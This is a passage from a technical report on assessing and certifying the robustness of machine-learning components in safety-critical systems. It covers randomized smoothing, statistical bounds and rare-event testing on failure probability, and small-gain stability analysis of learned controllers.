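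A uniform brightness shift of 0.1, such as a passing cloud might cause, has an L2 norm of about 39, roughly forty times the certified radius. Certifying it would require a σ of at least 10, which is ten times the full brightness range. Sensor noise of one grey level per value has a norm of about 1.5, which also exceeds the radius. The certificate therefore does not guarantee that the vote stays the same under such faint noise, although it probably would, because g already averages over far stronger noise.

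Other kinds of noise do not solve the problem. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) states that, for Gaussian noise, the L∞ radius is the L2 radius divided by √d, where d is the number of input values. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that a very broad class of noise distributions cannot improve on this rate. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) showed in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that any noise that certifies a fixed L∞ radius for every possible f must grow in proportion to √d in nearly all pixels, until it obscures the image.

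Cohen and colleagues offer the partial answer that a higher-resolution image tolerates more noise. Averaging a 224-by-224 image down to 56 by 56 combines 16 pixels into one and cuts the noise to a quarter, so the larger image can take four times the σ and get four times the certified radius. But the L2 size of a uniform brightness shift is also four times as large, so the margin against that shift stays the same. The extra noise may also completely obscure a distant obstacle that covers only a few pixels.

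*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) makes the stronger claim that the L2 radius itself shrinks as d grows. The claim relies on an upper limit equal to 5/√d times the distance within which a given share of the noise falls. For Gaussian noise of fixed σ, however, that distance grows as √d, so the limit is roughly 5σ at any resolution, which is consistent with the ceilings in the table.

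With few inputs, the radius can be useful. Suppose an assessor smooths the four-input grid classifier of Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis with σ = 0.05, or 10 MW of noise on the load and 15 MW on the wind farm. If all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same class, R is 0.19 under L2 and half that under L∞. The load could then change by up to 19 MW and the wind farm by up to 29 MW at the same time, along with similar changes in the two generators, without changing the smoothed classifier's output. Smoothing may also suit industrial sensors. *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026) applies it to a classifier for gases.

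### The vote has to go into service

The certificate covers g but not f alone, which may fail on an input very close to x. An operator who wants the certified margin must therefore install the noise and the vote along with the component, and accept their drawbacks.

The first drawback is lower accuracy. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers got 67 per cent right with σ = 0.25, 57 per cent with σ = 0.5 and 44 per cent with σ = 1. Raising σ allows larger certified radii but reduces accuracy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets σ vary from one input to the next. The theorem requires σ to be constant inside the certified region, so the method uses a second smoothed model to choose σ and certifies that this choice stays the same nearby. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii. The method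 raised certified accuracy at both small and large radii, but needed about 60 per cent more computation.

Computing time is the other drawback. Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics card. A train at 160 km/h covers almost 5 kilometres in that time. A vote without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, or 7 metres of travel, but it abstained on 12 per cent of images because the result was too close. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1 per cent. Faster hardware can shorten these times, since the copies can run in parallel, but the operator still needs a fallback for abstentions. They can occur even within the certified radius, because the certificate describes an ideal vote over infinitely many copies, which may be almost tied near the edge of the radius.

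An assessor can take as long as needed to certify test images, but a new camera image will almost never lie within 0.95 of one of them. Certifying a margin for each image in service therefore requires a faster method. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual samples is enough, with minimal loss. That may be true on average, but the clearest images lose more, because the largest margin that can be certified falls from 3.81σ to 2.46σ when the number of samples drops from 100,000 to 1,000.

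Other researchers train a second network to predict the result of the vote in one pass. In *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024), such a network predicted too large a radius for about a fifth of test images, by roughly 27 to 37 per cent on average. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by comparing the network's predictions with sampled votes on a separate set of images and subtracting a safety allowance from every later prediction. Its certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the full sampling method's.

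RRISE's guarantee is weaker than the original in two respects. It holds on average over images like those in the comparison set, not for each image separately. It also guarantees only that the smoothed classifier keeps its class throughout the radius. The system in service runs the predicting network, which might give a different answer at a perturbed input. The method is not fully black-box either, because the predicting network starts from f's weights. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices, but its method also needs the network's internals and replaces part of the network with a linear approximation.

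Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that a certificate can be false if the operator discards noisy copies on which f has low confidence and counts only the rest. Suppose the filter discards 90 per cent of the copies and 90 per cent of the survivors vote "clear". Only 9 per cent of all copies then both survive and vote "clear". The proof limits how much this 9 per cent can change as the input moves, but the limit does not apply to the 90 per cent share among survivors, because the number of survivors can change too. In a one-dimensional example with σ = 1, the survivors' shares give a radius of 0.19, although the decision changes at 0.10. Khilji and colleagues also found changed decisions inside the radii calculated this way for a published confidence filter. They propose dividing each class's votes by the number of all copies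 and using the two-class formula, which gives exactly 0.10 in the example.

### Denoisers for a bought-in model

The theorem holds for any f, but the certified radius is small when f performs poorly on noisy inputs. Lin and colleagues show that certified accuracy drops sharply for models trained without noise. When σ is moderately large, the noisy copies do not resemble the images in an ordinary set of photographs. Suppliers can train the model on noisy images, which a buyer with only query access is unable to do.

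*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoids this by putting a denoiser in front of the unmodified classifier to clean each noisy copy. The certificate stays valid because the denoiser and classifier together are just another f. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, as the denoiser in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. They certified 71 per cent of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 without retraining either part.

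In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with a different aim. They noticed that denoised pictures differ slightly from clean ones, and fine-tuned the classifier on the denoiser's worst errors. In the table below, certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

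| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | R = 0.5 | R = 1.0 | R = 2.0 | R = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey levels per value, if spread evenly over 224 × 224 pixels | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Classifier trained on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Denoiser and unmodified classifier (tested by Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Denoiser and fine-tuned classifier (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

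The third row of figures is the relevant one for a bought-in model, because fine-tuning needs access to the weights. It is based on only 100 images, so sampling error could move the 62 per cent by nearly ten points either way. This may account for much of the gap from Carlini and colleagues' 71 per cent. The denoiser has 552 million parameters, compared with the classifier's 87 million, and must run on every noisy copy.

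The denoiser's errors are a further concern for obstacle detection. Hedayatnia and colleagues report that Carlini's team described them as hallucination. A denoiser that removes a small object on the track from the input could produce a large, valid margin for the answer "clear".

Assessors should ask for certified accuracy at the radius they need rather than the average radius that many papers quote. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024), Sun, Mao and colleagues prove that a trivial classifier can achieve an arbitrarily large average. Gains on easy images can also raise the average while robustness on hard ones gets worse.

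### Boxes, numbers and physical changes

An obstacle detector usually returns box coordinates as well as classes. Coordinates cannot be combined by voting, so median smoothing takes the middle value of the outputs instead. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) explains that the median is used because a few extreme outputs can shift the mean a long way but barely affect the median.

By the flat-boundary argument, any perturbation of L2 size up to r leaves the new median between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) percentiles of the outputs on noisy copies of the original input. For r = σ, these are roughly the 16th and 84th percentiles. Suppose a model predicts a damping ratio of 5 per cent for a grid, and these percentiles are 4.6 and 5.3. No perturbation of that size can then push the smoothed prediction outside that range, so the prediction passes if the tolerance τ is half a percentage point. The assessor has to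 widen the range a little because the percentiles are also estimated from samples.

*LipSSD* (2026) reports that median smoothing provides guarantees for bounding boxes and classes, but describes it as difficult to deploy where detection has to be fast. Smoothing also extends to models that issue commands in words. Seferis and colleagues treat a robot's finite list of actions as classes and use a second model to match each answer to an action. The certificate depends on a bound on the second model's error rate.

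Rotation, fog and blur change almost every pixel, so noise on the pixels gives little protection against them. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that certificates based on pixel distances are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts of the picture. The assessor can instead add noise to the physical quantity. For a uniform brightness shift, the assessor draws one random number per copy and adds it to every pixel, which reduces the problem from 150,528 dimensions to one. With σ = 0.1, full agreement among 100,000 copies certifies every uniform shift of up to 0.38, including the shift of 0.1 that was forty times too large for pixel noise. Unlike a sweep in small steps, this leaves no gaps between the values tested. The certificate covers only uniform brightness shifts, so it would not extend to one combined with a raindrop on the lens.

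The theorem carries over if two changes in a row equal one change of the combined size. Brightness shifts satisfy this until pixels reach pure black or white. Rotations satisfy it only approximately, because rotating a digital picture requires estimating new pixel values, and the certificate must allow for that error. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists earlier work that certifies rotations, shifts of the picture and more general transformations, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing* (2024) points to a version for gamma correction, a non-linear brightness adjustment. Blur and fog are harder to handle. Their strength cannot be negative, so Gaussian noise does not suit it directly. Fog also hides distant objects more than near ones, so simulating it properly requires the distance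 to every point in the picture, which a single camera does not measure.

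## Statistical bounds on the probability of failure

An assessor can simulate fog or blur at random strengths, run the component on each altered image and count the unacceptable outputs. The count gives an upper bound on the probability of failure. Unlike a smoothing certificate, the bound applies to the component as supplied, so the operator does not have to add noise to the inputs or take a vote over the outputs. The method also works for any perturbation that the assessor can draw at random. However, it gives a weaker guarantee, because it can show that failures within the perturbation domain are rare but not that they are absent.

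### Sample sizes

Suppose the component fails with probability p on each random perturbation. The chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is above p_max, this chance is below (1 − p_max)ⁿ, so the assessor picks an n that makes (1 − p_max)ⁿ no larger than α:

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p_max).

For small p_max, the number of failure-free tests required, n, is close to ln(1/α)/p_max, or 4.6/p_max at 99 per cent confidence (α = 0.01). At that confidence, certifying a p_max of 0.001 takes 4,603 tests without a failure. Cutting α from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million only triples n.

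Good components often fail this test. One with a true failure rate of half p_max gets through only one time in ten. The assessor can allow some failures and use the exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. After k failures in n tests, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly α:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α,

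where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. With k = 0 this reduces to the zero-failure rule. For a p_max of 0.001 at 99 per cent confidence, the requirements are as follows.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed (approx.) | True failure rate that passes nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,603 | 1 in 44,000 |
| 1 | 6,640 | 1 in 12,500 |
| 2 | 8,400 | 1 in 7,600 |
| 5 | 13,100 | 1 in 4,200 |
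| 10 | 20,140 | 1 in 2,900 |

The assessor has to choose a row before testing. Adding tests after each failure until the count fits some row raises the chance of a false certificate above α. Letting the supplier try again also raises it. With five attempts at α = 0.01, an unacceptable component has up to a 5 per cent chance of passing at least once.

*CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies learned control policies from simulated runs, uses the exact bound because the usual normal approximation is unreliable when p is near 0 or 1. With no failures, the approximation gives a margin of error of zero, even after only ten tests. The exact bound requires independent tests. Random perturbations of one image meet this requirement, but a thousand successive camera frames of the same obstacle may provide little more information than one test. *CORE-RL* resets its simulator to a fresh random state before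 every run to keep the runs independent.

### Hoeffding's inequality and the 10⁻⁹ target

Some assessments average a quantity that is not simply pass or fail, such as a robustness score for each image. Hoeffding's inequality covers the average of n independent values that are known in advance to lie between 0 and 1. The probability that the true mean exceeds the sample mean by t or more is at most

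exp(−2nt²).

Hoeffding's inequality also works for failure counts, with each failure scored as 1. If no test fails, the assessor sets t = p_max and needs n = ln(1/α)/(2·p_max²) tests. Because p_max is squared, n grows rapidly as p_max gets smaller. The inequality requires this many tests because it allows for values that vary widely between 0 and 1, whereas a count of rare failures varies very little.

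| p_max, at 99% confidence | Zero-failure rule | Hoeffding, no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 459 | 23,026 |
| 0.001 | 4,603 | 2.3 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 million | 2.3 × 10¹² |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

Levy and Perl write that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance the sample size for a p_max of 10⁻⁹ at 99 per cent confidence. This is true, but they do not give the number, which is 2.3 × 10¹⁸ runs, more than anyone could carry out. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) ran an image classifier with roughly 2 million parameters 5 million times in about an hour. At that speed, the runs required by Hoeffding's inequality would take more than 50 million years. Testing under the zero-failure rule would take 38 days, or less on several machines.

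A p_max of 10⁻⁹ is therefore achievable for perturbations of a single image, provided the assessor uses the zero-failure rule. Certifying an average over the whole ODD is much harder, because each of the 4.6 billion tests needs a new image drawn according to the operational profile. The aviation target that Levy and Perl adopt is also a rate per operating hour, not per image.

### RoMA: fitting a curve to the scores

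RoMA tries to estimate rare failures from far fewer tests. Levy and Perl describe four steps:

1. Draw random perturbations of one input, none larger than ε.
2. Run the component on each and record the highest score that any wrong class receives.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, using the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails. If they do not, apply the Box–Cox transform and test again.
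4. Calculate how many standard deviations z the failure threshold lies above the mean score. The estimated failure probability is 1 − Φ(z).

The Box–Cox transform replaces each score s with (s^λ − 1)/λ, or with ln s when λ = 0, with λ chosen to make the distribution of the scores as close to normal as possible. The threshold goes through the same transform.

Because it needs scores, RoMA cannot assess a detector that returns only "obstacle" or "clear", whereas the binomial bound works with decisions alone.

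Levy and Katz give an example in which 10,000 perturbations of one picture produced scores with a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. They set the threshold at 0.6, about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a failure probability of about 4 per cent. They did not count a wrong answer with a score below 0.6 as a failure, arguing that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when its confidence is so low. An assessor who adopts this rule has to check that the system gives this warning. The notation is easy to misread because δ stands for both the score threshold and the tolerable failure probability.

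Only 1,282 of the 10,000 test pictures had normally distributed scores before the transform. With the transform, RoMA returned a result for 82 per cent of queries in one experiment and 90 per cent in another. Levy and Katz suggest that when RoMA returns no result, a larger sample or a different input sometimes produces one, but switching would bias any average taken over the inputs.

### What agreement within 1 per cent shows

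To support RoMA's accuracy, Levy and Perl cite a comparison in which its results differed from exact counts by no more than 1 per cent. The exact count did not finish on any of the ACAS Xu networks in that comparison, although Levy and Perl name them as an example of networks small enough for exact counting.

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) makes the comparison using an algorithm from *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023). The algorithm needs the network's weights. It uses a formal verifier to check whether a region of inputs contains any failures and whether it contains any successes. If the region contains both, the algorithm splits it in half and repeats both checks on each half. The failure rate is the total size of the all-failure regions divided by the size of the original region.

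On the five ACAS Xu networks, the algorithm did not finish within the 24-hour limit. The property tested was that a network should not score "clear of conflict" highest when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. For the same networks and property, Marzari and colleagues had calculated intervals with an approximate version of the algorithm, which counts exactly in a randomly chosen part of the input space and scales up the result. The table uses these intervals, which have a confidence level of at least 99 per cent, where no exact count exists.

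| Network | Failure rate, exact or interval | RoMA's estimate | Exact count, time | RoMA, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs | 20.88% | 20.76% | 13 min | 8 min |
| 2 inputs | 55.44% | 54.44% | 6 min | 8 min |
| 2 inputs | 68.20% | 67.94% | 4 min | 8 min |
| 5 inputs | 10.60% | 9.64% | 44 min | 8 min |
| 5 inputs | 50.33% | 50.48% | 62 min | 8 min |
| 5 inputs | 95.35% | 95.41% | 59 min | 7 min |
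| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 0.45–5.01% | 0.82% | over 24 h | 13 min |
| ACAS Xu 2.3 | 1.23–4.21% | 1.76% | over 24 h | 11 min |
| ACAS Xu 2.4 | 0.74–3.43% | 1.04% | over 24 h | 15 min |
| ACAS Xu 2.5 | 1.67–4.10% | 1.91% | over 24 h | 11 min |
| ACAS Xu 2.7 | 2.35–5.22% | 2.79% | over 24 h | 10 min |

The agreement within 1 per cent comes from six small synthetic networks. RoMA's five ACAS Xu estimates all fall inside the intervals, but the intervals are 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points wide.

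These networks also fail far too often to test the main claim made for RoMA, that it can estimate rare failures. When a component fails on 10 or 50 per cent of perturbations, counting the failures in 10,000 tests gives the failure rate to within about one percentage point, without fitting a curve. Levy and colleagues found similar agreement for typing errors in the input to a text classifier, where the scores were not normal even after the transform. RoMA's estimate was 94.44 per cent robust and the exact figure was 94.61 per cent. But failures were not rare there either, since more than 5 per cent of perturbations caused one.

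An error of one percentage point is ten million times a target of 10⁻⁹, so an estimate of 10⁻⁹ with that error is compatible with a true failure rate of 1 in 100. RoMA also underestimated the failure rate for four of the six synthetic networks, which made them appear safer than they were.

### Extrapolating from a normal tail

In a normal distribution, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a threshold about six standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 1,000 samples is typically only a little over three standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated failure probability depends on the shape assumed for the distribution beyond the samples.

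Even if the assumed distribution has the right shape, its mean and standard deviation are estimates. With 1,000 samples, sampling error alone means the failure probability could be anywhere from about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 5 × 10⁻⁹. RoMA's fourth step does not account for this error, so it returns an estimate rather than an upper bound. An assessor could allow for the error by requiring a slightly higher z.

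The shape of the distribution is a bigger problem. Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom is so close to a normal distribution that 1,000 samples are often too few to tell them apart. Yet its probability of a value more than six standard deviations above the mean is about 4 × 10⁻⁷, or 400 times the normal figure. Passing the Anderson–Darling test shows only that the sample contains no clear evidence against normality, and a sample of 1,000 provides almost no information about events with a probability of one in a billion. The test therefore does not guarantee soundness by excluding scores that are not normal, contrary to what Levy and Katz argue.

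Failures may also come from a small pocket of inputs where the component behaves quite differently. If one perturbation in a million lands in such a pocket, 1,000 samples will miss it 99.9 per cent of the time, and the fitted curve will not reflect it. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the method could then certify an unsafe system.

An assessor cannot certify a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ from 1,000 queries alone, however they are used, for the same reason that queries alone cannot prove a worst-case margin. Another component could return identical scores at every tested input and still fail on one perturbation in ten million, a hundred times the target. Certifying the target from so few queries therefore requires assuming that no such component exists. Without an assumption of this kind, an assessor needs on the order of 1/p_max queries, roughly as many as the zero-failure rule requires.

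### Averaging by category with gRoMA

An assessor can use gRoMA to get a figure for all pedestrians rather than for a single image of one. It averages RoMA's results over the correctly classified images in a sample and applies Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of the average.

Results by category are useful because robustness varies between categories. In Levy and Katz's experiments, the average failure probability under perturbation was 0.6 per cent for pictures of trucks and 2.9 per cent for cats. An authority could therefore set a stricter limit for the categories that matter most, such as stop signs.

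*gRoMA* tested 100 images per category, taking less than 21 minutes for each category. The average robustness scores ranged from 99.52 per cent for cats and ships to 99.91 per cent for aeroplanes, though the aeroplane images all showed one Airbus model. A test counted as a failure if the score for the correct class moved by 0.07 or more, whether or not the image was misclassified. The tolerance on each average was 5 percentage points, more than ten times the gap between the best and worst categories. The true failure rate for aeroplanes could therefore be as high as about 5 per cent.

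Even that guarantee depends on a questionable step. Hoeffding's inequality requires limits that no value can exceed, but the paper replaces the full range of scores, 0 to 1, with five standard deviations either side of the mean. A few very fragile images could lie outside these limits. Levy and Katz's data suggest that such images exist. Their cat pictures had an average score of 97.1 per cent and a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and since no score can exceed 100 per cent, some must have been far below the average. With its limits, the paper reports a chance below 0.16 per cent for every category that an average over 100 images is at least 5 points too high. With the full range, the inequality allows a chance of up to 61 per cent, and an assessor would need about 920 images for a 5-point tolerance at 99 per cent confidence.

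### The two-stage scheme and the braking case

Levy and Perl build these tools into a certification scheme with two stages. First, the authority publishes p_max and the perturbation domain. A tester then calculates an upper bound on the failure probability and issues a certificate only if the bound is no higher than p_max. When the supplier updates the component, the tester samples it again using the same p_max and perturbation domain.

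The scheme separates a value judgement, the choice of p_max, from a measurement. Levy and Perl compare p_max to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents society tolerates and which an engineer could not derive from the car. Fixing p_max in advance also stops a supplier from choosing a threshold that its component happens to meet.

If the scores are not normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the perturbation domain until they are, or counting exhaustively. Narrowing should require the authority's consent, since the excluded conditions will still occur in service. A simpler remedy is to replace RoMA with the exact binomial bound, which works just as well in the scheme and requires neither scores nor an assumption of normality.

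Their worked case is the camera of a car's automatic emergency braking system. They set p_max at 10⁻⁹ per operating hour and divide it among three disturbances: glare from the sun or headlights, scratches on the lens, and electronic noise in the sensor. With ω as the exposure weight of each disturbance, the total must satisfy

Σ ωᵢ · P(failure | disturbance i) ≤ p_max.

In an example with invented figures, p_max is a probability per test, each of the three disturbances is allotted a third of it, and glare is present 5 per cent of the time. The failure probability under glare may then be as high as 6.7 × 10⁻⁹, and certifying this at 99 per cent confidence requires about 700 million tests without a failure. Sensor noise is always present, so certifying its bound requires 14 billion such tests. If each certificate has 99 per cent confidence, the confidence that all three hold is only guaranteed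 to be at least 97 per cent. Testing each disturbance separately also leaves out combinations, such as low sun on a scratched lens.

Levy and Perl did not measure a real braking system. They report no images, sample sizes or failure rates, and they leave full empirical validation to future work. They therefore have no data to support their statement that the case validates the method's statistical properties under industrially realistic conditions. The case shows how an authority could write the requirement, but not that any braking system can meet it.

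### Importance sampling

Rare-event methods direct more of the tests towards perturbations that are likely to cause failures. Importance sampling draws perturbations from a distribution in which failures are more common, then corrects the estimate by weighting each failure. The weight is the perturbation's probability density in service divided by its density in the test distribution.

Suppose a sensor error follows a standard normal distribution and the component fails when the error exceeds 6, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁹. Estimating this probability to within about 10 per cent by plain counting takes about 100 billion tests. If the assessor instead draws errors from a normal distribution centred on 6, half the tests fail and about 700 are enough.

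Suppose that the component also fails when the error is below −5. The true failure probability is then about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, but tests centred on 6 will almost never reach −5. The estimate therefore stays near 10⁻⁹, almost 300 times too low. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result and shows that the usual check, the spread of the weighted results, can reveal no problem even when the estimate misses most of the failures.

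Their remedy produces an upper bound under extra conditions. It first collects failures with any search method, then trains a classifier to draw a boundary wide enough to enclose every failure. Importance sampling then estimates the probability of the enclosed region, using test distributions centred on the most likely failure in each part of it. A poor classifier makes the bound too high, not too low. The guarantee that no failure lies outside the boundary depends on a monotonicity condition: if one disturbance causes a failure, any disturbance at least as large in every input must also cause one. This might hold for the closing speed of two vehicles but is implausible for the pixels of an image. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief and Bai, 2021) presents a later version and demonstrates it on driving algorithms.

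*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) obtains a finite-sample guarantee from the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the observed spread. The standard form of this inequality also requires an upper limit on the weights. Drawing a tenth of the tests from the service distribution would keep every weight at or below 10, and the bound would then hold even if the search had missed a failure region. But with n tests, the bound could never fall below about 120/n at 99 per cent confidence, so certifying 10⁻⁹ would take over 100 billion tests, whereas plain counting would take 4.6 billion if none failed.

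### Multilevel splitting and adaptive stress testing

Multilevel splitting approaches a rare failure in stages, using a score that rises as failure gets closer. Webb and colleagues use a classifier's highest score for any wrong class minus its score for the correct class, so a value of zero or more means failure. They draw 10,000 random perturbations and keep the tenth with the highest values. They then move copies of these in small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the value below the lowest one kept. They keep the top tenth again and repeat until the lowest value kept reaches zero. The failure probability is the product of the fractions kept, so nine rounds that each keep one tenth give 10⁻⁹.

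One test of splitting used a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of the 500 properties stated for the network, 172 can be violated. Splitting found a violation of each of the 172, usually in about 3 seconds. Plain sampling with 10 billion tests took about 3 minutes per property and missed the 8 rarest violations.

Splitting was clearly better at finding failures, but the plain samples still support a valid bound for those 8 properties. With 10 billion tests and no failures, the probability of failure is below 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ at 99 per cent confidence. Splitting gives only an estimate, whose bias depends on the number of random steps and the fraction of samples kept. If it finds no failure before the running estimate drops below a chosen floor, it returns zero. It could also return zero when failures exist but lie in an isolated pocket with no rising score around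 it. *SCARCE* (2026) points out that designing a suitable score takes detailed knowledge of where failures lie, and proposes learning the score from data instead.

Adaptive stress testing relies more on search. An algorithm learns from earlier runs which disturbances, applied step by step, are most likely to cause a failure. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied this method and a sampler based on a diffusion model to a commercial self-driving truck system. The disturbances shifted where the truck perceived other vehicles. Both methods found rare failures where plain random testing found none, and the researchers traced common patterns in the disturbances to flaws in perception.

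A failure found by targeted search can refute a worst-case claim and shows the supplier what to repair. It does not bound the failure probability, because the search is designed to favour failures. An unsuccessful search does not bound it either, because the number of attempts gives little information about the inputs that the search avoided.

### The scenario approach

The scenario approach gives a valid bound and suits components that return a number. For example, an assessor may want to know how far measurement noise can move a model's prediction of a grid's damping ratio. The assessor draws n random perturbations and finds the smallest tolerance τ that covers every observed change in the prediction. A new perturbation may still change the prediction by more than τ, but the approach bounds the probability of this.

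In general, the assessor fits d adjustable numbers to n random samples by solving a convex optimisation problem, which is one where any local best solution is also the overall best. The component itself can be as irregular as it likes. The probability that the fitted result fails on more than a share p_max of new samples is at most

Σ (from i = 0 to d − 1) C(n, i) · p_maxⁱ · (1 − p_max)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

This bound is the exact binomial formula with d − 1 failures allowed. For a p_max of 0.001 at 99 per cent confidence, fitting the tolerance τ alone (d = 1) therefore takes 4,603 samples, and fitting separate upper and lower limits (d = 2) takes about 6,640. The approach saves no samples compared with counting failures, but the assessor does not have to choose the tolerance in advance.

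*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses the scenario approach to certify one step of a system's behaviour from only observed changes of state. It draws the starting states uniformly, which it calls a natural choice for a black-box system. A uniform draw measures the share of possible states that are unsafe, which can differ greatly from the share of operating time the system spends in unsafe states. For example, a grid that runs close to its security boundary every winter evening could spend much of its operating time in a small set of unsafe states near that boundary.

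## Learned controllers in a feedback loop

A controller's output changes the train or grid it controls, which changes the controller's next input. A small error at one step can therefore grow over later steps, and a robustness margin for single inputs does not measure this growth.

Take a small grid whose frequency is x hertz away from its nominal value. Without control, three quarters of the deviation remains after each second. A learned controller measures x and adjusts generation, which shifts the frequency by u:

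x_next = 0.75x + u.

Suppose one supplier's controller computes u = 0.3x and another's computes u = −1.5x. The first is one-fifth as steep, so its certified margin is five times as large for any tolerance τ. But in the loop it multiplies the deviation by 1.05 every second, and a deviation of 0.05 Hz grows to more than 0.5 Hz within 50 seconds. The second controller multiplies the deviation by −0.75 every second, so the deviation changes sign each time but shrinks by a quarter. Ranking the two controllers by margin puts them in the wrong order because the margin doesn't account for the direction in which the output pushes the grid.

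### Gain and the small-gain theorem

Control engineers treat the controller and the plant (the train, grid or other system under control) as boxes that turn one signal into another. A signal's size ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared values over time. The gain of a box is the largest ratio of output size to input size that any input signal can produce. The example grid has a gain of 4, since a steady push of 0.01 Hz per second eventually holds the frequency 0.04 Hz away from its normal value, and no other signal has a larger relative effect.

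Let g be the controller's gain and e an outside disturbance, such as a sudden change in load, that adds to u. Then

‖x‖ ≤ 4(‖u‖ + ‖e‖) and ‖u‖ ≤ g‖x‖.

Combining the two gives ‖x‖ ≤ 4‖e‖/(1 − 4g), provided 4g is below 1. A limited disturbance then causes only a limited deviation, which Jin and Lavaei (2018) call input-output stability in *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*. More generally, by the small-gain theorem, a loop of two stable systems is stable if the product of their gains is below 1. Any controller with a gain below 0.25 therefore keeps this grid stable, even if it has memory, responds late or contains a neural network of any size.

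Stability alone does not guarantee a small deviation. With g = 0.2, the deviation can be up to 20 times the size of the disturbance, compared with 4 times without a controller.

The assessor also needs an upper bound on each gain, but tests give only a lower estimate, as sampling does for slopes. If the largest ratio in the tests is 0.2 and the controller's true gain is 0.3, the assessor calculates a product of 0.8 for a loop whose true product is 1.2. Tests would also give only a lower estimate of the plant's gain, so the figure of 4 is reliable only because it comes from a known equation.

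The small-gain theorem also fails to certify many good controllers. The rule u = −0.75x would remove the whole deviation in one second, but its gain is three times the limit. The theorem uses only the size of the controller's response and ignores its direction, so it does not distinguish a controller that opposes the deviation from one that reinforces it. It cannot certify any controller for a plant with infinite gain, such as a vehicle whose position keeps drifting after a brief push.

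### Gain and phase margins

A control margin measures how much the loop can change before it becomes unstable, whereas the certified margin described earlier concerns changes to one input. The gain margin is the factor by which the controller's commands can grow, and the phase margin is how far they can lag, measured in degrees of an oscillation. With u = −0.5x, the example loop stays stable until the commands reach 3.5 times their intended size. Its phase margin is about 104°, so it can tolerate three seconds of extra delay but not four.

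Seiler (2020) warns in *An Introduction to Disk Margins* that a small combined change in gain and phase can destabilise a loop even when its gain and phase margins are both large. In the example loop, doubling the commands and delaying them by one second leaves an oscillation that never dies out, although the loop easily tolerates either change alone. Disk margins cover such simultaneous changes.

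An assessor without access to the weights can look for these limits by scaling and delaying the controller's commands in a simulator. Learned controllers are rarely linear, so the result applies only to the conditions simulated. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) extends the disk margin to nonlinear changes of bounded gain, but it requires access to the network because it models the controller's activation functions.

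### Integral quadratic constraints

An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) describes a component by an inequality that its input and output signals satisfy when added up over time. A gain limit is one example: the sum of g²x² − u² is never negative. A sector constraint contains more information. If the ratio u/x always lies between α and β, then

(u − αx)(βx − u) ≥ 0

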